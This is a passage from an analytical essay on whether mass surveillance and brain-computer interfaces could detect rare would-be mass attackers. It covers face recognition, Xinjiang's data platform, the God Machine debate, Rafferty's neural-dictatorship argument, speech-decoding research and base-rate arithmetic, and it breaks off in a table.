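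With good portraits, face recognition has been accurate for years. In 2019, NIST reported that the best software failed to rank the right person first in only about 0.1 per cent of searches among 12 million people. This isn't directly comparable with the 2025 figure, because the 2019 result did not require the software to limit false matches. NIST also found that for at least 5 per cent of images, the software often ranked the right person first but scored the match too weakly to distinguish it from a false one, so a human had to decide. If a city searched a million faces a day and the same proportion applied, its staff would have to check at least 50,000 matches a day.

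Buyers don't always get the best software either. NIST's separate verification test, which checks whether two pictures show the same person, covers more than 350 algorithms. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that the algorithm ranked 112th in a border category missed 1.08 per cent of true matches when false matches were limited to one in a million.

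Face recognition is harder on the street than at a border desk because people look down, turn away and wear hats. Poor cameras alone are no longer a great obstacle. Biometric Update reports that when one company's software compared webcam pictures with 1.6 million good mugshots, it ranked the right person first in 99.93 per cent of searches. But in that test every search produces a candidate, and everyone the software was looking for was among the mugshots. A detective who has other evidence can use a list of candidates, but an automatic alarm would have to detect when a passer-by isn't in the database.

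Thirteen British police forces scan passing faces from vans, according to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), which compares six government and police systems in different countries. The paper cites University of Essex auditors, who found that officers had wide discretion and that procedures varied between deployments. The results therefore depend on who operates the van as well as on the software. Even flawless recognition would only identify people, so a member of the apocalyptic residual with no record could walk past the van without triggering an alert.

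### Following people's movements

Mobile phones already do part of what the freedom tag would do. Most adults carry one voluntarily, and phone companies and many apps collect its location. Governments can often buy this information instead of collecting it themselves. *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) describes how American federal agencies legally buy bulk data and can use it to identify the people behind anonymous social media accounts. Linking an account to a shop just once to get a discount may be enough to reveal the owner's real name and perhaps their home address.

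Sania and colleagues report that the American company Flock Safety has licence plate cameras in over 6,000 cities, and that its network connects to state and national databases, including one run by the FBI. Its customers include businesses and homeowners' associations. A national network has grown out of many local purchases, which is close to what Stross predicted. The connections also spread errors. Many of the police databases are reportedly out of date or wrong, so police can pursue the wrong driver even when a camera reads the plate correctly.

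All of these methods track objects, so a careful attacker can evade them by leaving his phone at home and taking a bus. An ankle tag is harder to evade because it stays on the body. Courts can order one for someone already convicted or charged, so supervisors know who is wearing it and which places he must avoid. The freedom tag would impose the same physical constraint on everyone, so supervisors would have no prior suspicion to narrow their search.

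Location is also weak evidence of what somebody is doing. In the easy-nukes world, an ankle tag would show only that the attacker was at home until the explosion. Location data can reveal a visit to a laboratory or a meeting between known plotters, so it is more useful against groups and against weapons that need special facilities.

### Cameras and the software that watches them

When Stross was writing, Britain had over two million cameras watching public places, and two years later he put the number at four million. Patel's figure of 100 million cameras for the United States is about one for every three or four people. Until recently, hardly anyone looked at most of the recordings. Ball says London has cameras everywhere but no one watches what they record, as people discover when their bicycles are stolen. A decade ago, the US National Security Agency was likewise collecting more communications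 data than it could analyse in real time.

AI models have largely removed that obstacle. Stanley (2025), in *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models*, compares the result to posting several police officers on every block and in every shop, park and other public space, constantly watching and noting details such as what people were wearing. No city could pay for that many officers, but it may be able to pay for the software. By June 2026, AI could also answer questions about video footage asked in ordinary language. In *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) singles out this development as the interesting one and connects it with his earlier argument that computers and networks made mass surveillance possible and AI makes mass spying possible. An investigator can now ask who carried a red bag into the station without having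 to know in advance which category to search for.

Ball goes further and says that all-pervasive surveillance is now only a matter of policy and budgets. In his example, a government preparing for protests buys data to identify the organizers, infiltrates their chat groups with AI-run accounts, and sets face recognition to raise an alarm when particular people cross a police line. This seems plausible with current technology. But protesters announce themselves, talk to each other and turn up at a known place. A single attacker who works at home and tells nobody gives the software much less data to work with.

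Searching old footage is also easier than giving a reliable warning as something happens. If nine out of ten clips are useless, an investigator loses a few minutes, but a live system that makes the same mistakes sends the police to nine innocent people. American schools have tried live detection with AI weapon scanners, which 404 Media reports have flagged notebooks as weapons and missed real weapons. One administrator called the day of the resulting confusion "the least safe day". The scanners only had to recognize a weapon at a doorway, a much simpler task than the freedom tag would have.

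Bostrom relies on a human officer to catch the software's mistakes. The Israeli military's Lavender system, which identifies suspected militants in Gaza as targets, is a warning that such a check can be cursory. Sania and colleagues cite a 10 per cent error margin in its identifications. The military says that analysts verify whether each target meets the legal criteria, but investigative reporters found that analysts spent only 20 seconds on each one, checking whether the target was male. Officers at a monitoring station would not be choosing targets for air strikes and might be more careful, but they would also have a long queue of alerts, mostly false alarms.

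### How China joins the parts together

Most of these tools belong to separate organizations, but in Xinjiang, a region in western China, the authorities have combined many of them in the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which the regional Public Security Bureau developed. The platform is only regional, but it comes closer to what Bostrom describes than the British vans or the American plate readers do.

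The platform collects information about the public and private lives of the region's Uyghur minority. According to Sania and colleagues, this includes biometric and medical data, utility use, location and digital communications. It also draws on databases unrelated to policing, such as records of second-hand car sales. Surveillance cameras feed into it, and several algorithms connected to the cameras try to detect whether a face is Uyghur. Officials add reports, for example that somebody has donated to a mosque or preached without permission.

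Joining the data lets each source fill gaps in another. For instance, a camera records a car but not who bought it, and the sales record supplies a name. The platform still depends partly on officials who find things out and type them in, so the sensors alone evidently don't collect everything the authorities want to know.

The weakest part is the final decision about whom the police detain. Investigators found that it depends on simple rules, even though the cameras use advanced computer vision. The reported signs of criminality include emotions, changes of facial expression and even skin pores, none of which is a sound reason to think that somebody is planning an attack. Collecting more data about a person does not help if the rule for interpreting it is arbitrary. Sania and colleagues argue that this combination of strong surveillance and poor judgement makes mass detention possible.

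The Chinese authorities have not published the results of any trial of the platform, and little is known about how they evaluated it. Outsiders can see that it enables detention on a large scale, which matters for the later question of authoritarian rule, but they can't tell whether it has found real plotters or how many it has missed. The platform is evidence that a determined state can bring the data together, but not that the state can then pick out the right people.

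### What is still missing

The largest physical gap is indoors. Street cameras, police vans and plate readers do not cover the inside of homes, where somebody with glass, metal and a battery would work. Phones and home cameras do operate there, but people can switch them off or leave the room. Bostrom's system avoids this gap because he assumes that most indoor spaces already have sensors, which allow people to remove their tags there. Installing and maintaining those sensors in a few billion homes would be a large part of the project, and his vignette gives no separate cost for it.

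The number of staff depends mainly on how often the software raises an alert. If it did so once a month for each person, and an officer needed five minutes to review each recording, the monitoring stations would need about 4.6 million officers. This assumes a population of 8.2 billion and officers who work 1,800 hours a year. If each officer earned the world's average output per person, about $15,400, their wages would take up around 6 per cent of Bostrom's budget. With one alert a day for each person, the stations would need about 139 million officers, whose wages would come to almost twice the entire budget. Neither figure includes the people who would respond in person. They would have to be near enough to arrive in time, even in remote villages that may not have a police station.

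Worldwide coverage is further off than any of the devices. The six systems in the comparison by Sania and colleagues serve different purposes, from catching welfare fraud in Amsterdam to collecting fares on the Moscow metro. Some have spread quickly, but democratic governments can also abandon such systems, as Amsterdam did with its fraud detector after audits showed that it was biased. The proposed system would cost 14 per cent of national output in a country that produces $1,000 a person, so richer countries would probably have to pay for monitoring in poorer ones and persuade them to accept it.

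Software also cannot yet recognize intent reliably. It can identify a person, an object or a familiar movement, but the teacher in her kitchen may look much the same whether she is preparing a lesson or making poison. The problem is worse for a weapon that hasn't been invented yet. Bostrom says that in some scenarios the system would have to be running before the dangerous technology exists, and developers would then have no examples of the forbidden act to train the software on. Once they had examples, the people who trained the software and the officers who checked its alerts would need to know what the weapon looked like, so a very large staff would share the secret.

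One response is to look for bodily signs of intention. Stross expected that surveillance might move from speech to pulse, pupils and possibly hormones, and then to attempts to monitor thoughts.

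## Neural interfaces as instruments of monitoring and control

A brain-computer interface records brain activity for a computer, stimulates the brain, or does both. Doctors use these devices to treat Parkinson's disease and to help paralysed people communicate. They matter for surveillance because they might reveal intentions, which a camera cannot show. If an interface could also change an attacker's intention, it could prevent the attack without police having to arrive in time.

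These possibilities depend on three functions. Reading turns brain activity into something specific, such as the word a person is trying to say. Inference draws a conclusion about the person from the recording, such as that he is lying or plans to kill somebody. Stimulation sends current into the brain to change how the person moves, feels or behaves.

A device that helps a paralysed patient talk only needs to read brain activity. A neural version of the freedom tag would also need inference, because a transcript of someone's thoughts is of little use until software or an officer decides whether it describes a plan, a daydream or the plot of a novel. A government that only wanted docile citizens might manage with stimulation alone, without knowing what anyone was thinking. The most ambitious proposal needs reading, inference and stimulation to work perfectly on everyone at once.

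### The God Machine

Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, imagine a computer that monitors everyone's mental states and can alter them within nanoseconds without the person noticing. It intervenes only to prevent terrible acts such as murder, torture and rape. When someone is about to decide on such an act, or has just decided, the computer changes their mind or makes them forget the idea.

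Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, imagine a machine that interferes with people's freedom but leaves petty theft and tax evasion alone. They explain that such interference is bad in itself, so only preventing something worse can justify it. They doubt that anybody will ever build the machine, but use it to ask whether there is a good reason for the horror most people feel at the idea.

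The God Machine would protect against easily made weapons better than any camera. It would only have to recognize a decision to kill, whereas the freedom tag's software has to recognize the weapon, which may not have been invented yet. It would also raise no false alarms for an officer to review. Persson and Savulescu suggest that it might prevent unintentional harm too, but it could not detect a danger that nobody knew about.

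*Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* questions whether such a small intervention makes sense, given how philosophers usually understand the links between beliefs, desires and intentions. Suppose the machine deletes a man's decision to destroy a city but leaves the hatred that led to it. He will probably soon make the same decision again. To prevent this, the machine would have to remove the hatred, and perhaps the beliefs that support it, which would change him far more than deleting one decision would. The problem would be most severe with members of the apocalyptic residual.

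### What freedom would people lose?

The philosopher John Harris has argued against Savulescu and Persson for years. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he claims that the only reliable ways to make people more moral are education, upbringing and general improvements in thinking. He also values what he calls the "freedom to fall", meaning the freedom to choose wrongly, and considers the God Machine "horrific".

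Persson and Savulescu defend it with an argument from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Suppose a mechanism in your brain would force you to decide rightly if you were about to decide wrongly. You weigh the reasons and decide rightly on your own, so the mechanism never operates. You could not have decided otherwise, yet you acted for the same reasons as someone without the mechanism, and you seem to deserve the same praise.

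Harris compares this to sitting in a room without knowing that somebody has locked the door. Persson and Savulescu agree that you are not free to leave, but they think you still stay freely. If you could have tried the door but didn't because you wanted to stay, it would be odd if a lock you never tested made your staying unfree.

This argument works for people who would never commit murder anyway, but not for those who would, and they are the only reason to build the machine. Savulescu and Persson defend these people's loss of freedom by pointing to the victims. They observe that the law already forbids serious crime and write, "What we weren't free to do, the God Machine makes strictly impossible," in a passage quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate. The review also quotes the philosopher David DeGrazia, who warns against exaggerating the value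 of freedom when moral behaviour matters so much too.

Harris also objects that people could no longer learn from their moral mistakes, and he compares life under the machine to selling oneself into slavery. Persson and Savulescu answer that people could still learn from lesser wrongs, and that nobody's moral education is worth the torture of a child. They accept that the machine goes further than the law, because a person can break a law and take the punishment. But they think the machine is closer to a social contract than to slavery, because it blocks so few acts.

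Counting the blocked acts may be the wrong way to measure the loss of freedom. Philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Better Living Through Chemistry* uses Philip Pettit's idea that freedom requires "non-domination". Pettit imagines a slave whose powerful but kind master never interferes. The slave can do whatever he likes, but only while the master stays kind, so most people would not call him free. Similarly, a machine that can change any motive has power over everyone, even if it only ever uses that power on murderers.

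A police force could also misuse its power, so the risk of misuse alone does not show that the God Machine is worse than ordinary law enforcement. Citizens can argue against a law, disobey it, and vote out the government that passed it, but the God Machine could stop them from wanting to do any of these things.

### Who decides what the machine prevents

Harris asks how anyone would regulate or review the machine. Persson and Savulescu reply that a democratically elected assembly could do it. The assembly would decide borderline cases, and might add a type of act to the blacklist if people started committing it often. Some acts, such as killing and torturing innocent people who have not consented, could never be taken off the blacklist, and others could never be taken off a whitelist of permitted acts. If members were about to move one of these acts to the other list, the machine would interfere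 with their decision.

Persson and Savulescu admit that this limits democracy, but point out that democracy is fallible. They cite Hitler, describing him as democratically elected in 1933. In fact, President Hindenburg appointed him chancellor after elections had made his party the largest in parliament.

The permanent lists would protect people against a future Hitler only if the right people wrote them. Even with a ban on killing the innocent, somebody has to decide who is innocent, and whether the ban covers a doctor who switches off life support or a pilot who bombs a weapons factory near houses. Constitutions also make some rules hard to change, but people living under a bad one can at least recognize the mistake and campaign against it. Under the God Machine, the legislators would change their minds without noticing, and they could not tell whether the machine was protecting the innocent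 or whoever had programmed it. A founder who put "overthrowing the government" on the blacklist would lock in his regime by the same mechanism.

Persson and Savulescu note that billions of people are comfortable with the idea of a God who knows all their thoughts, and they suggest that there may be no right to privacy for the machine to violate. But believers trust God partly because they think he is perfectly good and nobody can control him, whereas a computer's owners and engineers could control it.

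### Compulsory moral enhancement

The God Machine would not necessarily count as moral enhancement. As *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* points out, someone who has lost only the freedom to act may keep their immoral motives. Persson and Savulescu's practical proposal is to improve the motives themselves by strengthening sympathy and the sense of justice, for instance with drugs. *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (Persson and Savulescu, 2011) argues that humans can now wipe out life on Earth and that traditional moral education is probably not enough to prevent it.

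Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, objects that their original proposal made the treatment compulsory. They made it compulsory because the people who most need moral enhancement are the least likely to volunteer. This reason is even stronger for mass destruction, because somebody who wants to destroy civilization will not seek treatment to remove that desire. A voluntary programme would mostly reach people who were never dangerous, so it would provide little direct protection.

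Sparrow thinks compulsory enhancement differs from compulsory education even if both produce the same brain. A teacher has to be able to justify what she teaches, and a pupil may one day convince her that she is wrong. Someone who gives another person a drug to change his motives only has to ask whether it works.

It is also unclear what such a drug would do. Sparrow notes that ecstasy increases compassion, but more compassion can make people behave worse when morality requires them to follow a principle or help a stranger instead of a friend. Persson and Savulescu partly agree, since they want people to feel more sympathy *in response to reasons for it* and think good judgement remains necessary. No drug is known to have such a precise effect.

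Making people docile is probably easier, and Sparrow expects authoritarian governments to be interested. He argues that nobody should trust a government with the technology until there are strong democratic institutions, international rules, and citizens who can resist demagogues. But a society with all of these might deal with its dangers without changing anybody's brain.

### Rafferty's argument about permanent dictatorship

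Jack Rafferty (2021), a charity director writing in the *Journal of Futures Studies*, examines what a dictator would do with real neural interfaces. The economist Bryan Caplan suggested in 2008 that brain scanning could help dictatorships last. Rafferty thinks Caplan underestimated how soon this might happen and overlooked brain stimulation, which Rafferty considers the greater danger.

He begins with the ways in which dictatorships fall from within. Ordinary surveillance can miss a party official who hides his doubts and waits for an opportunity. If everyone wore an interface that could reveal attitudes, the official would be found out before he had told anybody, and a rebellion could not get started. (Rafferty expects companies to collect neural data to improve their products, and governments to demand it from them.)

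Stimulation would then let the state act on what it found. It could cause pain whenever somebody thought about resisting, or reward loyalty with pleasure. A captured rebel with an implant might even willingly lead the police to his friends. If the technology were good enough, the state could prevent anger at the government altogether and wouldn't need to identify dissidents. Violent repression often loses a regime support, but adjusting people's emotions would not provoke riots.

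Caplan and George Orwell both thought that a totalitarian state would be safest if it covered the whole world, because its subjects would have no freer country to envy. Rafferty argues that neural interfaces remove this requirement, since a state could use them to control envy. A single country that also had nuclear weapons to deter invasion could be secure against enemies at home and abroad.

Free countries would still sometimes collapse into dictatorship, but they would no longer recover. Rafferty concludes that if "democracies are mortal but dictatorships live forever", every country eventually becomes a dictatorship.

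The long-run outcome depends heavily on whether fallen countries can ever recover. Suppose a free country has a 10 per cent chance of falling in any century and fallen countries never recover. Half of the free countries would be gone after about 660 years, and eventually none would be left. If recovery is possible, the long-run share of free countries is *r*/(*p* + *r*), where *p* is the chance per century that a free country falls and *r* is the chance that a fallen one recovers. With *p* at 10 per cent and *r* at only 1 per cent, one country in eleven would be free at any time. That would be a terrible world, but not a permanent global tyranny, because some fallen countries could still be expected to recover.

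Rafferty's paper gives no overall probability. An earlier draft, from 2020, estimated the chance of permanent global totalitarianism through brain-computer interfaces within 100 years by multiplying five probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it:

| Step | Cautious estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable interfaces become widespread | 70% | 85% |
| Some government uses them to control much of its population | 30% | 70% |
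| This kind of totalitarianism spreads across the world | 5% | 10% |
| It reaches practically everyone | 90% | 95% |
| It lasts until humanity ends | 90% | 95% |
| **All five** | **0.85%** | **5.4%** |

The draft rounds the cautious figure to 1 per cent, with only moderate confidence that it is correct to within a factor of ten. For comparison, it converts Caplan's estimate of a 5 per cent risk of lasting global totalitarianism over 1,000 years into about 0.5 per cent per century.

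The 70 per cent figure is the least well supported. It is based on the assumption that mind-controlling interfaces are easier to develop than artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things a human can), which a 2011 survey had given an even chance of being developed by 2100. The draft also cites a survey in which 86 per cent of specialists expected interfaces for healthy users to be on sale within ten years. A gaming headset would count as such an interface, so the survey is poor evidence about devices that can enforce loyalty.

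### Replies to Rafferty

One commenter on the draft, who had looked into the subject at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought general AI would probably arrive before mind-reading and mind control, because these require a complicated connection to living tissue and it is hard to run experiments on human brains. AI has progressed much faster than neural implants since 2020, which supports this prediction. The commenter thought some of the estimates were too high, but that the 5 per cent for global spread might be too low, because a state could come to dominate the future by outgrowing its rivals without conquering anyone.

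The same commenter objected, more fundamentally, that free societies could also use interfaces to make themselves stable. Soldiers and police officers could swear to uphold human rights and constitutional government, and outsiders could inspect their interfaces to check that they meant it. A general planning a coup would then have trouble finding troops who had passed the test and would still follow him. In the formula, Rafferty considers the case where interfaces reduce *r* to zero, and the commenter replies that they could reduce *p* as well. If both fell to 1 per cent, half of all countries would be free in the long run, and if *p* fell to zero first, no more free countries would fall.

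This would require less than a God Machine, because the soldiers would cooperate and the inspectors would ask about one specific promise instead of searching for unknown plots. But a soldier who promises honestly today may want something else in ten years, so the inspectors would have to repeat the test. Somebody would also have to check the inspectors, because a general who controlled the test could use it to dismiss every officer loyal to the constitution. The commenter suggested that leaders might similarly prove to each other that they had no secret weapons programmes, which would help with the dangers between states that surveillance of individuals does little to reduce.

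Other readers of the draft doubted that thought control would be complete. A device that punishes a certain pattern of brain activity might teach people to stop having the thought, or to have it in a form the device doesn't detect. The state could update its software, but the patterns would keep changing, in millions of brains that are organized differently. Regulators might also restrict implants to medical use. Rafferty's scenario needs devices that can both read and stimulate the brain accurately and are cheap enough for most of a population.

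Rafferty considers several defences. Countries could ban or stigmatize non-medical implants, although he expects such rules to weaken in a crisis. Limiting the spread of implants would be difficult because they need no rare material comparable to enriched uranium. Companies could satisfy customers with headsets that only read brain activity, but the headsets' success might increase demand for implants. He also suggests that an electromagnetic pulse, which destroys electronics, could free people from their implants. The pulse would also destroy electronics in hospitals, and he doesn't discuss how an implant's sudden failure would affect the person wearing it.

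### Reading speech from the brain

The best results in reading brain activity come from people who have lost the ability to speak. The essay *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026) describes a system by Willett and colleagues that turned one woman's attempted speech into text at 62 words a minute, with a vocabulary of 125,000 words and a word error rate of 23.8 per cent. She had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement, and attempted to say more than 10,000 sentences to train the system.

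Training has since become faster. In 2024, Card and colleagues reported on a man with ALS whose implant reached 99.6 per cent accuracy on a 50-word vocabulary after half an hour of training. After another 1.4 hours of training, it reached 90.2 per cent on a 125,000-word vocabulary, and it later settled at 97.5 per cent. He used it to converse at about 32 words a minute. Metzger and colleagues have achieved 78 words a minute using electrodes on the surface of the brain, with a 25 per cent error rate and a vocabulary of about 1,000 words.

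None of these systems would work on a person who refused to cooperate. The software learns by comparing brain activity with sentences the participant is trying to say, so someone who doesn't try gives it nothing to learn from. It also has to learn each brain separately. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* forecasts that models trained on many people will cut this calibration from hours to minutes.

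The essay also reassures readers that a patient's private thoughts "remain untouched" by these implants. The implants record from the motor cortex, which controls movement, so they intercept a command on its way to the muscles. Private thoughts involve other regions.

In 2025, Kunz and colleagues at Stanford University studied inner speech, or silently talking to oneself, in four people with implants in the motor cortex. When participants imagined saying sentences, the system decoded them from a vocabulary of 125,000 words and got about a quarter of the words wrong in the best case. It also detected some numbers when participants counted shapes on a screen without being asked to say the numbers silently. The team then trained one decoder to ignore inner speech and made another that stayed off until the participant imagined an unusual password, which it recognized over 98 per cent of the time.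 The privacy of such an implant therefore depends partly on how engineers train its software.

Detecting that someone is counting is still far from detecting that they are planning an attack. The participants had cooperated for many hours before the decoder recognized anything, and much of thought is not in sentences. Someone planning an attack may think about it in images, or not think about it at all while being monitored.

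Reading brain activity without surgery is slower and less precise. Tang and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in the brain. After three participants had each listened to stories in the scanner for about 16 hours, software could use their brain scans to produce text with roughly the meaning of a new story. A decoder trained on one person performed barely above chance on another. Participants could also defeat the decoding by counting or thinking about something else.

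Two years later, Tang and Huth found a way to adapt an existing decoder to a new person in about an hour, even if that person only watched silent films. The person still has to lie motionless in a machine weighing several tonnes. Caps that measure electrical activity through the scalp are portable, but their signal is much poorer. In 2025, a team at Meta decoded what volunteers were typing and got about a third of the characters wrong with a large magnetic scanner and about two thirds wrong with a cap.

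### Detecting lies and intentions

Reading a person's words through a neural interface does not necessarily reveal whether they are true. Rafferty cites an experiment that used infrared light to study deception and another in which a consumer headset detected that people had seen a face they could not consciously remember. He concludes that interfaces will offer "an easy and accurate way to detect thoughtcrime".

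In experiments of this kind, researchers usually tell volunteers when to lie, often about something trivial such as a playing card, and then compare their brain activity when lying and when telling the truth. Real liars have more to lose and may have rehearsed their stories until telling them takes no special effort. They can also interfere with the test. Ganis and colleagues (2011) found that fMRI detected every lie in the laboratory, but the rate dropped to 33 per cent when participants made tiny finger or toe movements while certain items were on the screen.

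Courts have treated such evidence differently. In 2008, an Indian judge relied partly on a brain test in convicting a woman of murdering her former fiancé. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the authorities could not give suspects such tests without their consent. In 2012, an American appeals court upheld the exclusion of an fMRI lie detection test in the fraud case of psychologist Lorne Semrau.

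A reliable lie detector would not be enough to find attackers, because using one requires a suspect and a question. A monitoring system would have to search everyone for plans whose details are not known in advance. People imagine violence far more often than they commit it, so a system that read violent thoughts accurately would still have to determine who intended to act. Because real attackers are rare, even a small error rate at that step could produce more false alarms than correct detections.

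### Stimulating the brain

Brain stimulation is a more mature technology than mind-reading. Surgeons have implanted deep brain stimulators in more than 160,000 people, mostly to treat movement disorders. Older devices send pulses at a fixed setting, while newer "closed-loop" devices measure a signal associated with the symptoms and adjust the current in response. In Parkinson's disease, the signal is usually a rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles per second in a small region deep in the brain. American regulators approved such a device in 2025.

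Closed-loop treatment can also affect mood. In 2021, doctors in San Francisco reported on a woman with severe depression whose implant detected a pattern linked to her worst symptoms and responded with short bursts of stimulation. Her depression lifted. The doctors had first spent ten days testing different places in her brain and asking how she felt, because the right location varies between patients.

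*Superintelligence, Superintimate* claims that there is "no practical obstacle" to moving from such therapy to nudging people's decisions. This claim goes well beyond the evidence. Relieving one woman's depression is different from making her love a particular politician. Two of the studies that Rafferty cites on conditioning and aversion used mice with brain cells genetically altered to respond to light. They show that circuits for reward and avoidance exist, but nobody has used them to give a person a chosen political opinion.

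Crude coercion would need much less. Once an implant is in place, the current acts whether or not the person consents, and causing distress takes less precision than creating loyalty. The person would still need surgery, and probably individual tuning. The following table compares the techniques from the point of view of somebody who wants to use them on an unwilling population:

| Technique | Without cooperation | On a person it was not trained on |
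|---|---|---|
| Implanted decoding of attempted speech | No | No, needs at least half an hour of training |
| Implanted decoding of inner speech | Only fragments, after cooperative training | No |
| fMRI decoding of language | No, the person can disrupt it | Only after about an hour of adaptation |
| fMRI lie detection | Unreliable, simple tricks defeat it | Sometimes in the laboratory |
| Closed-loop stimulation | Physically possible once implanted | Needs individual tuning |

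A tyrant could therefore use this technology before a government trying to prevent mass destruction could. The tyrant can target known opponents and accept mistakes, since frightening an innocent official may still serve his purpose. A government looking for an unknown attacker needs accurate inferences about people who have given no cause for suspicion, and inference is the least developed of the three functions.

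Both would struggle to reach a whole population. Elon Musk's Neuralink, the best-known company in the field, reported in September 2025 that 12 people had its implant. Even if that number had grown a thousandfold by late 2026, only about one person in 700,000 worldwide would have one.

### The law on neural data

Chile was the first country to protect neural data in its constitution. A 2021 amendment required legislators to protect brain activity and the information derived from it. In 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company that sells headsets, to delete brain data it had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the amendment.

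In the United States, Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. Connecticut's definition covers only signals from the central nervous system, while California's also includes signals from nerves in the rest of the body. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It calls for explicit consent, warns against using the technology to monitor employees' productivity, and advises against non-medical use by children.

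The American laws mainly restrict companies. This helps against the commercial collection that Rafferty expects to come first, because a government cannot demand recordings that a company never kept. But the laws would not stop a government from collecting the data itself. Chile's constitution binds the state, but a government determined to put implants in its citizens would presumably be willing to change the constitution.

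Design rules could make such a change of purpose harder. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* recommends that implants decode signals on the device and transmit only the result, such as the intended sounds, so that no one can collect the raw recording. For stimulators, it proposes fixed limits on voltage and frequency, with a clinical review before anyone exceeds them. It would also restrict commercial devices to motor regions unless the patient agreed to wider access, but the Stanford experiment shows that this rule alone would not keep inner speech private.

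These protections would last longer in hardware than in software. A government that can update implants remotely can remove a software limit from every patient overnight, but it would have to operate on each person again to replace a chip that physically cannot transmit raw recordings.

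## Whether monitoring can find a rare attacker

Any monitoring system, whether it relies on cameras or brain scans, has to separate a few dangerous people from everyone else. Three numbers determine how well it can do this. Sensitivity is the share of attackers that the system flags. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent people that it flags. The base rate is the share of attackers in the population. Engineers can improve the first two, but they have no control over the base rate. When attackers are very rare, most of the people flagged by even an accurate system are innocent.

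### One attacker in a million

If one person in a million is willing to cause mass destruction, the world's 8.2 billion people include 8,200 potential attackers. Suppose a monitoring system catches 99 per cent of them in a year and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would catch 8,118 attackers and miss 82. It would also flag about 8.2 million innocent people, roughly 1,000 for every attacker it catches.

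A flag raises the chance that a person is an attacker from one in a million to about one in a thousand, but the officer who receives the alert should still expect the person to be innocent.

When attackers are rare, the number of false alarms per attacker caught is close to *f*/(*sb*), where *f* is the false-positive rate, *s* the sensitivity and *b* the base rate. One in a million is only a guess, so it is worth seeing what happens to the same system if the guess is wrong:

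| Base rate | Attackers in the world | Attackers missed | False alarms per attacker caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 82,000 | 820 | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,200 | 82 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 82 | about 1 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | probably none | 1 million |

If attackers are rarer than Bostrom supposes, the system misses fewer of them, but many more innocent people come under suspicion for each attacker it finds.

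If every innocent person has the same 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, about 7 per cent of them will have at least one in 70 years. In practice, false alarms would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as chemists, farmers who store fertilizer, and anyone with unusual habits.

As the system caught attackers, it would flag more innocent people for each one left to find. If people stay willing to attack for 20 years on average, about 410 new attackers appear each year. Once the system has caught nearly all the existing attackers, only the new ones are left to find, but it still flags 8.2 million innocent people a year, or about 20,000 for each new attacker.

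### How accurate the system would have to be

Bostrom expects that if easily made bombs had ruined a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter, though he does not recommend this policy. If one person in a million is an attacker, the system in the example would jail ten times as many innocent people per attacker as even that public would accept. Its yearly false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01 per cent, and even then the police would jail some 810,000 innocent people in the first year.

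How many attackers the system can miss without risking the devastation of civilization depends on how deadly their weapon is. If each attacker could kill ten million people, the 82 missed at a sensitivity of 99 per cent could kill 820 million between them, which is below Bostrom's threshold for such devastation. If each could kill a hundred million, the same 82 could kill everyone in the world.

If a single attacker is enough, the expected number of misses, 8,200 × (1 − *s*), has to be below one, which requires a sensitivity of about 99.99 per cent. An average of one miss still leaves a 63 per cent chance that at least one attacker gets through, if the misses are independent. Cutting that chance to 1 per cent would require a sensitivity of about 99.9999 per cent. These figures assume that everyone the system misses goes on to attack successfully, which is too pessimistic, since many would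 lose interest or fail.

It would also be nearly impossible to check that a system was this sensitive. Testers can easily measure its false-positive rate by running it on millions of ordinary people. But to be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one attacker in 8,200, they would have to test it on about 24,600 real attackers without a miss, which is three times the number of attackers in the example. Volunteers could act out attacks, but they might not behave like real attackers.

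### Jailing people on a 1 per cent probability

A state without universal monitoring might try something cruder. Bostrom mentions preemptive incarceration, perhaps of anyone whom "some set of unreliable indicators" gives a more than 1 per cent probability of trying to destroy a city. At exactly 1 per cent, the state would imprison 99 innocent people for each attacker, which is close to the hundred-to-one bargain. The overall ratio would be somewhat lower, because some prisoners would be well above the threshold.

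The argument for the policy is about expected deaths. A person with a 1 per cent chance of killing a million people represents 10,000 expected deaths, and one wrongful imprisonment seems small by comparison. But this reasoning sets no minimum probability for jailing someone. If the weapon could kill a billion people, a person chosen at random, with a one-in-a-million chance of being an attacker, would represent 1,000 expected deaths, so the argument would support jailing anyone at all. Anyone who wants to stop at 1 per cent needs a further reason, presumably based on what the state owes to people who have done nothing.

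The probability itself would be hard to trust, because attempts to destroy cities are too rare to show whether a score of 1 per cent means 1 per cent or a tenth of that. An insurer can check its estimates because thousands of its customers have accidents every year. Detention would also remove the evidence needed to check a score, since a prisoner who never attacks may have been harmless or may have had no opportunity.

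Bostrom also suggests a milder policy, which would only bar people under weak suspicion from the equipment and materials they would need for an attack. This would hardly affect most people, since few want a DNA synthesizer, but it could end a biologist's career. It would be useless against a weapon made from glass, metal and batteries.

### Second checks and suspicious acts

Defenders of monitoring can reply that a flag need not lead to prison. It could lead to a second, more careful look, and most innocent people would never notice. Suppose that everyone the system flags goes through a second check that clears 99 per cent of innocent people and recognizes 99 per cent of attackers, and then through a third check that is equally good:

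| Stage | Innocent people still under suspicion | Attackers still under suspicion | Attackers missed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alert | 8.2 million | 8,118 | 82 |
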